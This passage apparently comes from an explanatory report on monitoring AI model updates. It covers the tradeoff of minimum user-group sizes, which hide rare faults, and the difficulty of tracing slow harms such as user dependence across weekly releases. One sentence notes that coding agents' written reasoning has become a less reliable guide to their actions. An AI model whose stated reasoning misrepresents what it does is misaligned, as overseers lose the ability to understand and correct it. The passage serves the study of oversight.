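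The disagreement matters most for publishing results, which outsiders could use to check a company's claims about an update. One defence is to require more users in each group, and Anthropic plans to raise its minimum substantially for future studies. But a higher minimum hides rare faults. In a sample of 250,000 conversations, a fault that affects 1 in 10,000 appears about 25 times, so a minimum of 50 would remove it or merge it with something else. A developer could partly avoid this problem by letting a few reviewers read conversations from users who have explicitly agreed to it, although those users may differ from everyone else.

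Monitoring coding agents has a further difficulty, because their written reasoning has become a less reliable guide to what they are doing.

Harm that takes weeks to appear is harder still to monitor. Each Anthropic Insights study uses its own random sample, so a developer can't use these studies to track whether the same people become more dependent on the model. Even if it could, it might have released several more updates by the time the harm appeared. With weekly updates, a problem that takes six weeks to develop could have begun with any of the last six or more versions. Rolling back to the version before all of them would also remove every improvement since then. A long-term comparison group like the one Facebook keeps would show whether the updates had done harm overall, but the developer would need a separate group for each update to find out which one was responsible.
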